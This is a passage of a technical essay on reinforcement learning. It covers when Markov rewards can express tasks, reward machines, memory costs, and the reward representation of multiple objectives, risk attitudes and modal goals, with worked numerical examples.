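| Worth something once only | Only if the episode ends there | Whether it has happened |
| A before B | No | Whether A has happened |
| Never the same action twice running | No | The last action |
| Always move in the same direction | No | The last direction |

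In every row except the first, the same step should earn different rewards after different histories. This doesn't prove that Markov rewards can't represent these tasks, because a task only requires the right ranking, and some other reward might produce it. Discounting can favour one order over another. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, then at γ = 0.9 going to A first returns 2.9 and going to B first returns 2.8.

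But this reward fails once the agent can also repeat itself. Suppose a courier makes two round trips from a depot, each to A or to B, and only a trip to A followed by a trip to B is useful. A-then-B beats A-then-A only if a trip to B earns more than a trip to A, and it beats B-then-B only if a trip to A earns more than a trip to B. These requirements contradict each other, so no Markov reward on the plain state expresses the task.

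The last row is the inexpressible grid task from Abel and colleagues. A simple Markov reward can express it if the state also includes the direction of the last move. The reward is −1 whenever the agent changes direction and 0 otherwise. A nine-cell grid then has 45 states, because the last direction can be any of four or "none yet". Always going left, right, up or down has a value of 0, and any behaviour that includes a turn has a negative value. But at γ = 0.9, a single turn at step 50 lowers the value by only about 0.005, which a learner might not detect.

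Practical tasks often combine these patterns. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) describes a hospital robot that should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours and should visit all the rooms in a given order. If each step is an hour, the state must include the hours since the last pill and the robot's progress through the rooms.

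### Enlarging the state

The smallest example from Thiébaux and colleagues has two states, which we can picture as a fire that is out or lit. When the fire is out, the agent can try to light it with either of two methods, one that works 10 per cent of the time and one that works 50 per cent of the time. When the fire is lit, the agent can keep it going or put it out. The only reward is 1, for the first time the agent lights the fire. With γ = 0.9, using the better method until it works has a value of 0.82.

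Markov rewards on these two states give the agent an incentive to do things that aren't part of the task. With a reward of 1 at every step while the fire is lit, the value from the start is 8.18, and nearly all of that comes from keeping the fire going. A reward of 1 each time the agent lights the fire instead encourages it to put the fire out and relight it.

Adding one bit to the state to record whether the agent has lit the fire before solves the problem. There are now four states: out and never lit, lit for the first time, out again, and lit on any later step. Only the second has a reward. The available actions and the probabilities of their outcomes don't change, so each sequence of events in the original process corresponds to exactly one in the enlarged process, with the same reward at every step. The agent can therefore follow any policy for the enlarged process in the original one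 by remembering what has happened, and the policy has the same value in both.

Working out by hand which facts to add can be very difficult in a larger problem, so researchers have looked for ways to describe the rewarded behaviour and let a program work out what needs to be remembered.

### Rewards attached to formulas

Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with words for time, such as "always", "next" and "until". Fahiem Bacchus, Craig Boutilier and Adam Grove used it in 1996 to specify rewards that depend on the past. *Anytime State-Based Solution Methods for Decision Processes with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Kabanza and Slaney, 2002) uses a version that refers to future times and includes a dollar sign meaning "The reward is received now".

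Let p stand for "the fire is lit", and suppose that p is false, true, false, true and true at five successive moments. Small changes in the formula produce different patterns of reward:

| Formula | Meaning | Rewards at the five moments |
|---|---|---|
| always (if p, then $) | A reward whenever the fire is lit | 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| always (if p, then always $) | A reward at every moment from the first lighting on | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
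| not p, until (p and $) | A reward for the first lighting only | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 |

A reward at every moment would also satisfy the first formula, which doesn't rule out rewards when the fire is out. Thiébaux and colleagues therefore give only the rewards that a formula requires.

Their program turns a formula into memory by rewriting it after each step to describe what must still hold. The third formula stays the same while the fire is out. Once the fire has been lit and the agent has its reward, no requirement remains. The formula therefore has two possible forms, which correspond to the two values of the extra bit.

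The program builds only the enlarged states that the planning method reaches. The 1996 approach could find the smallest possible enlarged process, but only after a lot of preparatory computation. In 1997 the same researchers published a quicker translation, which produced a larger process and relied on the planning method to skip the irrelevant parts.

### Reward machines

A reward machine keeps track of the relevant history more visibly. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it as a finite set of machine states with a starting state, possibly some final states, and two functions. A separate labelling function takes the agent's latest step (s, a, s′) and lists the notable events that have just occurred, such as reaching A. Given the machine's present state and these events, the machine's first function, δᵤ, determines its next state, and the second, δᵣ,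 determines the reward. (This is the simple version. In the general version, each machine state supplies a whole Markov reward function instead of a number for each event.)

A machine for "A, then B, rewarded once" needs three states:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: still has to reach A | A | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | Anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁: has reached A, still has to reach B | B | u₂ | 1 |
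| u₁ | Anything else | u₁ | 0 |
| u₂: finished | Anything | u₂ | 0 |

If the agent reaches B, A, A, B and B in that order, the machine passes through u₀, u₁, u₁, u₂ and u₂, and the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 0. The first visit to B earns nothing because it comes before A, and the last earns nothing because the agent has already been rewarded. In the example from Toro Icarte and colleagues, A is a coffee machine and B is an office. The episode ends without a reward if the agent steps on a decoration.

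The reward depends on history if we look only at the agent's location s, but it is Markov on the pair (s, u), where u is the machine's state. The labelling function uses only the latest step, and both the next machine state and the reward depend only on u and the resulting events. If the agent takes action a, the probability of moving from (s, u) to (s′, u′) is therefore

p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise,

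where L is the labelling function. Nothing earlier appears in this formula, because u already contains everything about the past that affects the reward. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes each machine state as encoding how far the agent has advanced towards its goal.

Standard learning methods therefore work on the pairs, and a program with access to the machine's rules can also learn faster. When an agent without coffee walks into the office, the program can calculate what the same step would have earned with coffee and learn from both cases.

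Adding a machine doesn't make every task expressible. Policies in the enlarged process can also respond to the machine's state, so there are new sets of acceptable policies to express. The improvement argument from the gates example applies to any finite process with at least two states and two actions, so Markov rewards on the pairs still can't express some of those sets.

A reward machine with a single state can represent any Markov reward. With more states, it can also represent a reward that depends on which of finitely many regular expressions matches the history. Regular expressions are patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition, such as "any number of steps, then A, then any number of steps, then B". Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a machine can't count visits without limit, because it would need a new state for each number.

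An approximation is often good enough. If each ice cream is worth half as much as the one before, all those after the tenth are together worth less than 0.2% of what the first is worth. A machine with eleven states, one for each count from zero to ten ice creams eaten, can therefore treat any further ones as worthless with almost no error.

### The price of memory

When ten items are each worth collecting only once, as with the ten berry bushes, the state must show which ones the agent has already taken. Tracking this takes up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 memory states, and each extra item doubles the number. Other preferences about ten items need much less memory or much more.

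| What affects the worth of the next item | Memory states for ten items |
|---|---|
| How many items the agent has taken | 11 |
| How far the agent has got through a fixed order | 11 |
| Which items it has taken | 1,024 |
| How often it has taken each, from zero to three times | 1,048,576 |
| Which items it has taken and in what order, with no repeats | 9,864,101 |

The number of memory states multiplies the number of plain states. On a grid of 100 cells, keeping track of ten items with yes-or-no variables gives 1,024 combinations per cell, which can produce 102,400 states. The reward may still be easy to write down using those ten variables, but finding a good policy is hard.

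In *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023) study rewards with diminishing returns. For example, a drone photographing a field gains less new information from a picture if it has already photographed a neighbouring patch. A reward is submodular if an extra item never adds more to a larger collection than to a smaller one within it. Prajapat and colleagues prove that even finding a policy close to the best one is hard in general, including in environments small enough to list every state in a table. Enlarging the state makes these rewards Markov but cannot remove this difficulty.

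One method rewards each step by how much it adds to what the agent has already covered, and it has been shown to work well under some assumptions about the environment. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) surveys similar methods, including one that replaces the problem with a series of ordinary additive-reward problems.

### A separate factor for each pleasure

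Sometimes a calculation can take account of repetition without adding counts to the state. Moskovitz, Hromadka and colleagues (2023), in *A State Representation for Diminishing Rewards*, consider rewards that shrink by a fixed proportion with each visit. After n earlier visits to state s, the next visit earns

λ(s)ⁿ × r(s),

where r(s) is the reward for the first visit and λ(s) is between 0 and 1. For the person in the ice-cream example, λ is 0.5 for ice cream and 1 for the book. If a reward disappears after one visit, λ is 0.

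When a reward shrinks each time it is collected, it is provably impossible to calculate a policy's value in the usual way, from the immediate reward and the value of the next state. For example, eating an ice cream halves the worth of future ice creams but not of future books, and a single number for the value of the future doesn't show how much of it comes from each.

Moskovitz and colleagues solve this by keeping the future itemised. For each state s′, they calculate Φ(s, s′), a discounted visit count in which every visit to s′ counts λ times as much as the previous one. It follows a simple rule:

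- If the agent is at s′ now, Φ is 1 plus γλ times its expected value at the next step.
- If the agent is anywhere else, Φ is γ times its expected value at the next step.

A visit to the ice-cream stall therefore reduces the stall's entry but not the library's. To find the policy's value, we multiply each entry by the reward for a first visit and add the results. When every λ is 1, Φ is the ordinary discounted visit count ρ, and the sum is the earlier formula V = R·ρ. For an agent that stays in one state forever at γ = 0.9, that state's entry in Φ is 10 if λ = 1, about 1.82 if λ = 0.5, and 1 if λ = 0.

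On a grid of 100 cells, this table has 10,000 entries. Adding one bit of memory for each cell would produce up to 2¹⁰⁰ memory states. The method can use the smaller table because it evaluates policies that depend only on the state without added memory. But a person who wants to eat one ice cream and then switch to her book still has to remember whether she has eaten it.

The formula also doesn't account for recovery over time, so an ice cream eaten last summer reduces the worth of today's as much as one eaten five minutes ago. It therefore fits a stock of berries that never grows back better than it fits appetite. In the simulations, agents stayed too long at rewarding places when their λ was too high and left too early when it was too low.

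### Stacks, noise and pictures

Finite reward machines can't handle tasks that require unlimited memory. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack, a pile of symbols that the machine can add to or remove from only at the top. In one of the paper's tasks, an agent must find treasure in a maze and return to the exit by the same route. The machine puts each outward move on the stack. At each step of the return, the agent must reverse the move on top, and the machine then removes that move. If the agent went up, up and right, it must go left, down and down.

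No fixed number of machine states is enough for routes of every length, but the stack can grow as needed. A stack that uses only one symbol works as a counter, so a machine can also reward an agent for delivering as many parcels as it collected.

Unlimited memory would be of little use if the agent had to learn a separate response to every possible stack, since four directions and up to ten moves give 1,398,101 stacks. But the agent needs only the top symbol to choose its next move home, so it has five cases to learn, including an empty stack. Varricchione and colleagues give a test for whether the top few symbols are enough. They compare their machines with the counting reward automata that Tristan Bester and colleagues introduced in 2024, which use counters instead of a stack. Automata with two or more counters can represent any pattern that a computer can recognise, but an agent that needs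 to see all the counters may have to learn exponentially many cases.

Even a pushdown machine, which has a stack for memory, can't exactly represent the worth of an endless series of ice creams if each is worth half as much as the one before. Its reward depends only on its state, the latest event and the top symbol on the stack, so it can take only finitely many values, whereas repeated halving produces infinitely many.

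Rewards can also vary by chance. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) describes a mining game in which the agent must find equipment, dig up gold or platinum, and take it to market, where the price fluctuates. An ordinary reward machine assigns one number to each sale, so a program that tries to infer the machine from experience may find none that fits, or build a huge one that reproduces the random prices. Corazza and colleagues assign a probability distribution to each sale instead. They prove that two machines with the same expected rewards lead to the same best policy, so the program has to learn only the averages. The program must be given the size of the noise in advance, and the noise must not be large enough to hide the difference between two rewards.

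All these machines depend on a labelling function, which someone usually has to write for each environment. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, replace it with conditions on the state itself, such as a range of coordinates. In one of their tasks, an agent visits two offices in order and then returns to the start, with rewards of 1, 2 and 10. Their program can also infer the machine, starting with a single machine state and looking for a new machine whenever the rewards contradict the current one.

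*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) starts from a task description in ordinary language, which a language model turns into a reward machine. A model that interprets images then decides which events have occurred. Since the image model makes mistakes, the agent keeps a probability for each machine state. The order of events helps to correct errors. For example, if a drawer has to be unlocked before it can open, a mistaken report of an open drawer can't complete the task while the drawer is still locked. But if the language model wrote a machine that misrepresented the task, the agent would be rewarded for the wrong behaviour however well it tracked the machine's state.

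### Is every reward Markov with enough memory?

Markov rewards can express all six patterns in the table once the state includes the right memory, and if the state includes the entire history, every reward is Markov. The limits of Markov rewards may therefore seem to come only from a poor choice of state.

This objection is largely right for most of those six patterns. A designer can reward a first visit by adding one bit to the state, and can reward variety by adding the last action. It would be odd to conclude from the plain-state proofs that numerical rewards can't represent such simple wishes.

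If the state is the entire history, no state occurs twice within an episode, and when episodes are long and varied, the agent will probably never see the same state again. An agent that estimates the value of each state separately would then have almost no experience of each one. Abel and colleagues call this the curse of dimensionality in the length of the history. A neural network can treat similar histories alike, but it has to learn which parts of the past matter.

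That can be hard even when the necessary memory is small. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained networks to cross a grid along an invisible path. Stepping off the path sends the agent back to the start, but the path stays the same, so the agent has to remember what it has found. When only success was rewarded, five types of network with memory succeeded in 14 to 20 per cent of attempts, and a network without memory in 6 per cent.

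An extra reward for each step forward along the path raised the best of these networks to 75 per cent. An extra reward for returning to familiar squares, designed to occur about as often, left all of them at 7 per cent or less. The frequency of reward therefore mattered less than whether it encouraged the network to remember the path. The networks had to remember a fact about the environment, not a condition for the reward, but an agent whose reward depends on history faces a similar problem if it does not receive the enlarged state.

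If the state includes the whole history, no state ever occurs twice, so Abel and colleagues' claim that Markov rewards help people reason about re-occurrences no longer applies. Even the smaller fix for the ice cream example treats the second ice cream as a different event from the first.

The claim becomes informative again if we limit the memory and ask how much a preference needs. "A, then B, rewarded once" needs three machine states. Before the agent reaches A, going to B would earn nothing, but going to A and then B would earn 1. After it reaches A, going to B alone would earn 1. After the reward, neither would earn anything. These three situations differ in what the agent could still earn, and a machine with only two states would have to use the same state for two of them.

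The kind of memory also affects whether a reward still measures "immediate worth". A picked bush and a full stomach are facts about the present, so adding them to the state corrects an incomplete description. But nothing in a grid cell shows which direction the agent came from. Adding that direction to the state makes the reward Markov, but the penalty for turning left then depends on how the move compares with an earlier one, not on anything about the present cell.

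## Proofs about competing values, risk and possibilities

A Markov reward could express all six patterns of repetition and order once the state included the right memory. Memory helps less with goals that weigh several values against one another or depend on what might happen as well as what does. Skalse and Abate prove limits on what one Markov reward can express when goals combine several rewards, are sensitive to risk, or concern what an agent is able to do.

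### Two villages and one pump

An operator pumps water every hour to either an upper or a lower village. One reward is 1 for each hour in which the upper village gets water, and a second reward is 1 for each hour in which the lower village does. At γ = 0.9, a village that gets water every hour has a discounted total of 10.

| Policy | Expected total, upper | Expected total, lower | Smaller total |
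|---|---|---|---|
| Always pump to the upper village | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Always pump to the lower village | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Toss a coin every hour | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A worst-off rule ranks policies by the smaller total, so it puts the coin toss first. No weighted sum can rank the coin toss above both of the others, because with weights w₁ and w₂ the policies are worth 10w₁, 10w₂ and 5w₁ + 5w₂, and the last is always halfway between the other two. No other Markov reward can either, because the visit counts of the coin toss are halfway between those of the other two policies.

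Some rules rank policies by their expected totals under several rewards. Skalse and Abate prove in general that a single Markov reward can reproduce such a rule's ranking of all policies only if a weighted sum of the original rewards also does.

The proof uses the fact that each total is a reward multiplied by visit counts. Suppose a Markov reward R reproduces the rule. Two policies with the same totals are tied under the rule, so they have the same value under R. Now take a policy that gives every action some probability, so that its visit counts can shift a little in any direction the environment allows. Any such shift that leaves all the totals unchanged also leaves the value under R unchanged. Because the value under R is linear in the visit counts, it must then be a weighted sum of the totals, possibly plus a constant.

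Four familiar rules fail this test except in special cases:

| Rule | How it ranks policies | When one reward is still enough |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-off | By the smallest total | The same total is the smallest under every policy |
| Strict priority | By the first total, with later ones only breaking ties | No later reward adds anything to the ranking |
| Targets | By how many totals reach their targets | No choice of policy affects whether any target is met |
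| Constraint | By the first total until it reaches a target, then by the second | No policy exceeds the target, none falls short of it, or both rewards rank policies alike |

The theorem is about ranking all policies, not just finding the best one. Suppose the operator can also split the flow, which gives each village half an hour's water every hour, for a total of 5 each. A reward of 1 for splitting and 0 for anything else makes splitting the only optimal policy. But this reward gives splitting a value of 10 and the coin toss a value of 0, although the worst-off rule ranks them equally.

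### Harsanyi's theorem and fair chances

The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem about societies in 1955. As Skalse and Abate summarise it, the theorem applies when a group and each of its members have their own utility functions, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever each member's expected utility is the same in both. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

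The theorem about rewards replaces the people in Harsanyi's theorem with rewards, but it doesn't follow directly from his. This form of Harsanyi's theorem assumes finitely many outcomes and compares every lottery over them. An environment can produce infinitely many courses of events, and the available policies can produce only some of the lotteries over them.

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi that a society may care about fair chances. If only one of two people can have a good, tossing a coin seems better than just giving it to one of them. The independence axiom rules out this preference, because it makes any lottery between two equally good outcomes as good as either outcome. The worst-off rule violates independence in the same way, since it ranks the two one-sided policies equally and the coin toss above both.

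That may be a reason to reject either independence or the rule. Suppose the operator tosses a coin only once and sends all the water to the winning village forever. The expected totals are again 5 and 5, so the rule ranks this as highly as hourly tosses, although one village is certain to get no water.

We could instead apply the worst-off rule to the totals the villages actually get. For a ten-hour day without discounting, the score is then the number of hours of water the worse-off village receives. Alternating between the villages scores 5, and a single toss at the start of the day scores 0. This goal does satisfy independence, and one Markov reward can express it if the state records which village is ahead and by how many hours. The reward is 1 for each hour of water given to a village that is behind, and 0 otherwise.

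That reward is an instance of a general method. In *Highly Incremental*, Schröer and Katoen (2026) turn a score based on one or more running totals into ordinary rewards by rewarding each step with the amount it adds to the score. The rewards sum to the final score, as in Bowling and colleagues' derivation of a history-based reward from utilities, but here the state needs only the totals, not the whole history.

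### Two rewards for the gates

Two rewards can also do without memory what one cannot. In the caretaker robot's task, which no Markov reward could express, Alice wanted exactly one of two gates open. Give one reward of 1 for locking a gate and another of 1 for opening one:

| Policy | Locking total | Opening total | Smaller total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock both | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Lock left, open right | 5.263 | 4.737 | 4.737 |
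| Open left, lock right | 4.737 | 5.263 | 4.737 |
| Open both | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The worst-off rule now ranks the two acceptable policies equally and above the other two. Requiring both totals to be at least 4 also separates the acceptable policies from the others. According to Skalse and Abate, Shuwa Miura proved in 2022 that constraints of this kind can express strictly more sets of acceptable policies than a single Markov reward.

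This works only if the robot can't act at random, which Abel and colleagues also assumed. A robot that tosses a coin at each gate has expected totals of 5 and 5, so it scores higher than either acceptable policy, even though it often leaves both gates locked or both open.

### Strict priority

A person who puts avoiding a fatal accident above everything else violates continuity, the axiom that some gamble between the best and the worst of three options is exactly as good as the middle one. Suppose she prefers a fast delivery to a slow one, and a slow one to an accident. The fast delivery is better if it carries no risk of an accident, but even a tiny risk makes it worse than the slow one, so there is no level of risk at which the two are equally good.

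Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences satisfying the three classical axioms other than continuity still have utilities, but each utility is a list of numbers. We compare two lists by their first numbers, then by their second numbers if the first are equal, and so on, as a dictionary orders words. Adding any multiple of an earlier number to a later one, using the same multiple in every list, doesn't change the ranking, but adding a multiple of a later number to an earlier one can. The theorem doesn't determine how long the lists must be.

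In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Mehran Shakerinava, Siamak Ravanbakhsh and Adam Oberman extend Hausner's result to sequences of events. They also identify a case in which two numbers are enough. In this case, they keep continuity for comparisons between safe lotteries and add a "safety first" axiom, under which any lottery with a positive chance of an unsafe outcome is worse than every lottery without one.

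The first number then measures safety. It is 0 for a safe outcome and −1 for an unsafe one, so for a lottery it equals the probability of a safe outcome minus 1. The second number is the ordinary utility for a safe outcome and 0 for an unsafe one.

Adding memorylessness, the axiom that past events don't affect preferences about the future, gives a rule for calculating these numbers one step at a time. If a step t neither is unsafe nor ends the episode, and h is the possibly uncertain future that follows, the utility u = (u₁, u₂) is

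u(t·h) = (u₁(h), [1 + u₁(h)] r(t) + γ(t)u₂(h)).

The term 1 + u₁(h) is the probability that the future is safe, so the present step's reward counts only if no disaster follows. Suppose a delivery robot earns 2 now, and the future has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, in which case it is worth 10. The future's utility is (−0.1, 9). With γ(t) = 0.9, the utility of the whole course is (−0.1, 0.9 × 2 + 0.9 × 9) = (−0.1, 9.9). Calculating it directly gives the same answer, because a safe course is worth 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, and 90 per cent of 11 is 9.9.

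Designers more often handle safety with a constraint or a penalty. These can lead to different choices, as a courier with three routes shows:

| Route | Chance of an accident | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0% | 30 |
| Medium | 1% | 20 |
| Fast | 5% | 15 |

Strict priority selects the slow route. A constraint that allows at most a 1 per cent risk selects the medium route. If an accident counts as a penalty in minutes, the fast route is best for penalties below 125, the medium route between 125 and 1,000, and the slow route above 1,000.

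A penalty of 2,000 minutes therefore selects the same route as strict priority, and Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. But no single penalty matches strict priority in every environment. If a detour takes an extra day and lowers the risk by one in a million, the penalty would have to exceed 1.44 billion minutes to select it.

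Constraints can also violate independence, under which mixing in something worse is never an improvement. Suppose the medium route is closed. The fast route breaks the 1 per cent limit, but a courier who takes it on one day in five and the slow route on the others has an average risk of exactly 1 per cent and an average time of 27 minutes. Under the constraint, this mixture therefore ranks above the slow route, which ranks above the fast one. The best policy under a constraint may need to be random in this way, and it can also depend on where the agent starts.

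Shakerinava and colleagues prove that strict priority avoids both problems, since some deterministic policy is best from every starting state. Their proof assumes that every multiplier on future utility is below 1, so as written it doesn't cover the safety-first formula, which multiplies the future probability of safety by exactly 1.

The main objection to strict priority is that it considers only safety unless two options are exactly equally safe. If every journey carries some small risk, and the risk estimates differ even in the ninth decimal place, delivery time never affects the choice. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals that allow no trade-offs may be uncommon in practice.

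### Risk and the total so far

A cautious person may prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually represent this preference with a utility function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root. The certain 5 then has a utility of 2.24, and the gamble has an expected utility of 1.66.

If this is her only choice, a designer can use these square roots as rewards. This fails when rewards accumulate, because two payments of 4 should have a utility of √8, or 2.83, but their square roots add up to 4. The person's preference also depends on what she has already earned. If she has 100, the certain 5 brings her utility to 10.247, while the gamble gives an expected 10.268, so she should gamble, as she should whenever she has more than about 10. A Markov reward can't produce both choices if the state doesn't include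 how much she has.

Skalse and Abate's second theorem covers every such utility function. If γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order, then one return equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. A designer using Markov rewards can therefore shift or rescale the return without changing this order, but can't transform it with the square root, the logarithm or the other standard functions for risk aversion.

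Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs a condition on γ, but it does. Suppose γ is 0.1 and three actions have rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. All later steps together can make a difference of at most about 0.11, so the first step at which two sequences differ always decides which is better. Changing the middle reward to 0.6 doesn't change the order of the sequences, but the new return isn't a rescaled version of the old one. This exception matters little in practice, where γ is usually 0.9 or more.

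The theorem also covers all sequences, including ones that can't happen in a given environment. If the environment branches like a tree, with only one route to each state, the state determines what the agent has earned so far. A designer can then give each complete route any return by choosing the reward at its end. But she has to know the tree in detail, and the same rewards would produce different behaviour in other environments.

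Exponential utility is a special case if the discount factor can vary. Suppose money isn't discounted and the utility of a total x is 1 − e^(−0.1x). Earning an amount r and then x more has the utility

1 − e^(−0.1(r+x)) = (1 − e^(−0.1r)) + e^(−0.1r)(1 − e^(−0.1x)).

This has the form required by temporal γ-indifference, with a reward of 1 − e^(−0.1r) and a discount factor of e^(−0.1r) for a payment of r. A payment of 5 has a reward of 0.393 and a discount factor of 0.607, so two such payments are worth 0.393 + 0.607 × 0.393 = 0.632, which is the utility of 10. A person with this utility prefers the certain 5 however much she already has, so she doesn't need to remember how much that is. Skalse and Abate exclude this solution by fixing γ.

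For other utility functions, the state can include the running total. The increment method then gives a reward of √(total + payment) − √total. A guaranteed payment of 5 gives a reward of 2.24 when the total is 0, but 0.247 when the total is 100. Storing the total takes fairly little memory. After 100 whole-number payments from 0 to 10, there are 1,001 possible totals, compared with 11¹⁰⁰ possible histories.

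The same method can express goals about how much an outcome varies. Schröer and Katoen compare two ways for a web server to query a database. In the first, each attempt takes one second and succeeds half the time. In the second, the server spends half a second setting up a cache, and each one-second attempt then succeeds two thirds of the time. Both take two seconds on average, but the variance is 2 for the first and 0.75 for the second. If successive seconds carry penalties of 1, 3, 5 and so on, the total penalty is the square of the time. The expected total is 6 for the first and, under an equivalent scheme, 4.75 for the second. The penalty for each second depends on how many have passed, so the state has to include the elapsed time.

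Schröer and Katoen also explain why it is better to add to the score in increments than to add the whole score at the end. A program that never finishes would never reach that final step, so its running time would count as zero.

### Accumulated reward with discounting

Bernardo Ávila Pires and colleagues develop the idea of adding past reward to the state in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*. They call the accumulated reward the agent's stock, and credit the method to a 2011 paper by Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott. After each step, the new stock is

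c′ = (c + r)/γ,

where c is the old stock and r is the reward. Dividing by γ expresses past rewards in terms of the present step. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 9 one step ago counts as much as a reward of 10 now.

The starting stock can also specify the goal. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple, rewards aren't discounted, and the agent tries to end with a stock as close to zero as possible. It will collect three apples and stop if its stock starts at −3, or stop after two if it starts at −2. One trained agent can therefore handle many targets. Ávila Pires and colleagues used the stock to set an agent's target score in an experiment with the video game Pong.

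For undiscounted tasks that end after a limited number of steps, their planning method can maximise the expected value of any function of the total. With discounting, multiplying all returns by γ must not change which of two lotteries is better. The square root meets this requirement, but the exponential utility above doesn't, because a person who has it becomes less cautious when all returns shrink and may then prefer a different lottery. Other researchers record the time as well as the total, which may remove the requirement.

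In endless tasks, a method that compares one step at a time can fail when the function has a sudden jump. Suppose an agent can either take a reward of 1 and finish, or wait, and its only goal is a return above zero. Waiting one more step never hurts, because the agent can still take the reward afterwards, so an agent using this method may wait forever and get nothing. Limiting how steeply the function can rise prevents this failure.

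Some measures of risk need more than a running total. One is the average return in the worst cases, such as the worst 10 per cent, which bankers call expected shortfall. Bäuerle and Ott showed that an agent can maximise it by choosing a benchmark in advance and then minimising the expected amount by which its return falls below that benchmark. Once the benchmark is fixed, rewards based on the running total are enough to find the best policy, but they still don't rank all policies correctly. With a benchmark of 5, guaranteed returns of 5 and 8 get the same score because neither falls short.

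Other attitudes to risk break the independence axiom. *Three Dogmas*, by Abel and colleagues, cites a paradox that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Many people prefer a guaranteed million to a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million.

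No assignment of utilities to the prizes fits both choices. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice requires 0.11 × u(1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × u(5 million), and the second requires it to be less. Abel and colleagues conclude that the independence axiom rules out risk-sensitive goals. That conclusion is too broad, because a person with a square-root utility is risk-averse and satisfies the axiom.

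Recording the rejected option in the state might help here, although recording the total doesn't. Getting nothing is arguably worse for someone who turned down a certain million than for someone who turned down an 11 per cent chance of it. If the state includes the rejected option, the two outcomes can have different rewards and the contradiction disappears, but the reward then depends on something that could have happened and didn't.

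### Being able to go back

Skalse and Abate call a task modal if it depends on what is possible. Their example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to where it started. The agent doesn't have to go back, so the record of its movements may not show whether it obeyed.

Suppose a robot can enter a stairwell. In one building the door opens from both sides, and in another it locks behind the robot. The present state, the action and the next state are the same in both buildings, but entering should be penalized only in the second. A modal reward can make this distinction because it depends on the environment's transition rule as well as the state and action.

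Skalse and Abate's third theorem states that every modal reward has an equivalent ordinary reward in each environment. We can construct it by inserting that environment's transition rule into the modal reward. But no single ordinary reward is equivalent in all environments, unless the modal reward doesn't really depend on the environment.

Memory doesn't solve this problem, since the robot may have the same history in both buildings when it reaches the door. Including a correct map in the state would solve it, because a program could then work backwards from the start to find every place from which the robot can return. Skalse and Abate think that requiring such knowledge defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, in which agents are supposed to learn in unfamiliar environments. This objection is weaker for a robot that builds its own map as it explores, although the reward is then only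 as accurate as the map.

An ordinary reward can still capture much of why being able to return matters. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will recall the robot, and it receives a reward of 100 if it comes back when called. Entering the stairwell that locks then lowers its expected reward by 5, while entering the other doesn't lower it at all. The reward is the same in both buildings, but the values differ. However, this treats the ability to return as useful rather than required, so the robot would give it up for any reward greater than 5.

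Modal tasks may be most useful when a designer doesn't trust her model. Skalse and Abate compare telling an agent to avoid unsafe states with telling it to avoid states from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one. The second instruction leaves a margin of safety if the agent's training simulator underestimated the dangers.

### Is one reward enough?

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and its abilities, including perception, language and social intelligence, can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They wrote that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. They regarded maximising cumulative reward as the general problem, and methods for several objectives or for risk as solutions to special cases. Peter Vamplew and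 colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough*.

The proofs support some of what Silver and his co-authors claim for scalar rewards. One reward can represent any weighted combination of objectives, but in general it can't represent any other kind of combination of expected totals. It can represent many attitudes to risk if the state includes the running total.

Trade-offs over time can also require memory. Suppose water is worth 1 an hour to the upper village with a discount factor of 0.9, and 1.5 an hour to the lower village with a factor of 0.5. The lower village's water is worth more in the first hour (1.5 against 1), but the upper village's is worth more in the second (0.9 against 0.75) and in every later hour. The best plan therefore switches villages after an hour, and a Markov reward can express it only if the state includes the time.

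Vamplew and colleagues argue that methods for lists of rewards are more general than methods for single rewards, reversing the earlier claim. A single reward is a list with one entry, so a method that handles lists also handles single rewards. This is true, but an agent with a list still needs a rule for choosing actions. If the rule is to maximise the expected value of some function of the totals actually received for each reward, then an agent with a single reward and a record of those totals would make the same choices.

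Their argument about flexibility is more convincing. Suppose the operator has weighted the two villages equally, then decides that water for the lower village matters three times as much. An agent that has stored a separate total for each village can immediately recalculate the values of the three original policies as 10, 30 and 20. An agent that has stored only the sums has a value of 10 for every policy, and has to learn again. A single reward can express either set of priorities, but it doesn't keep the information needed to switch between them.

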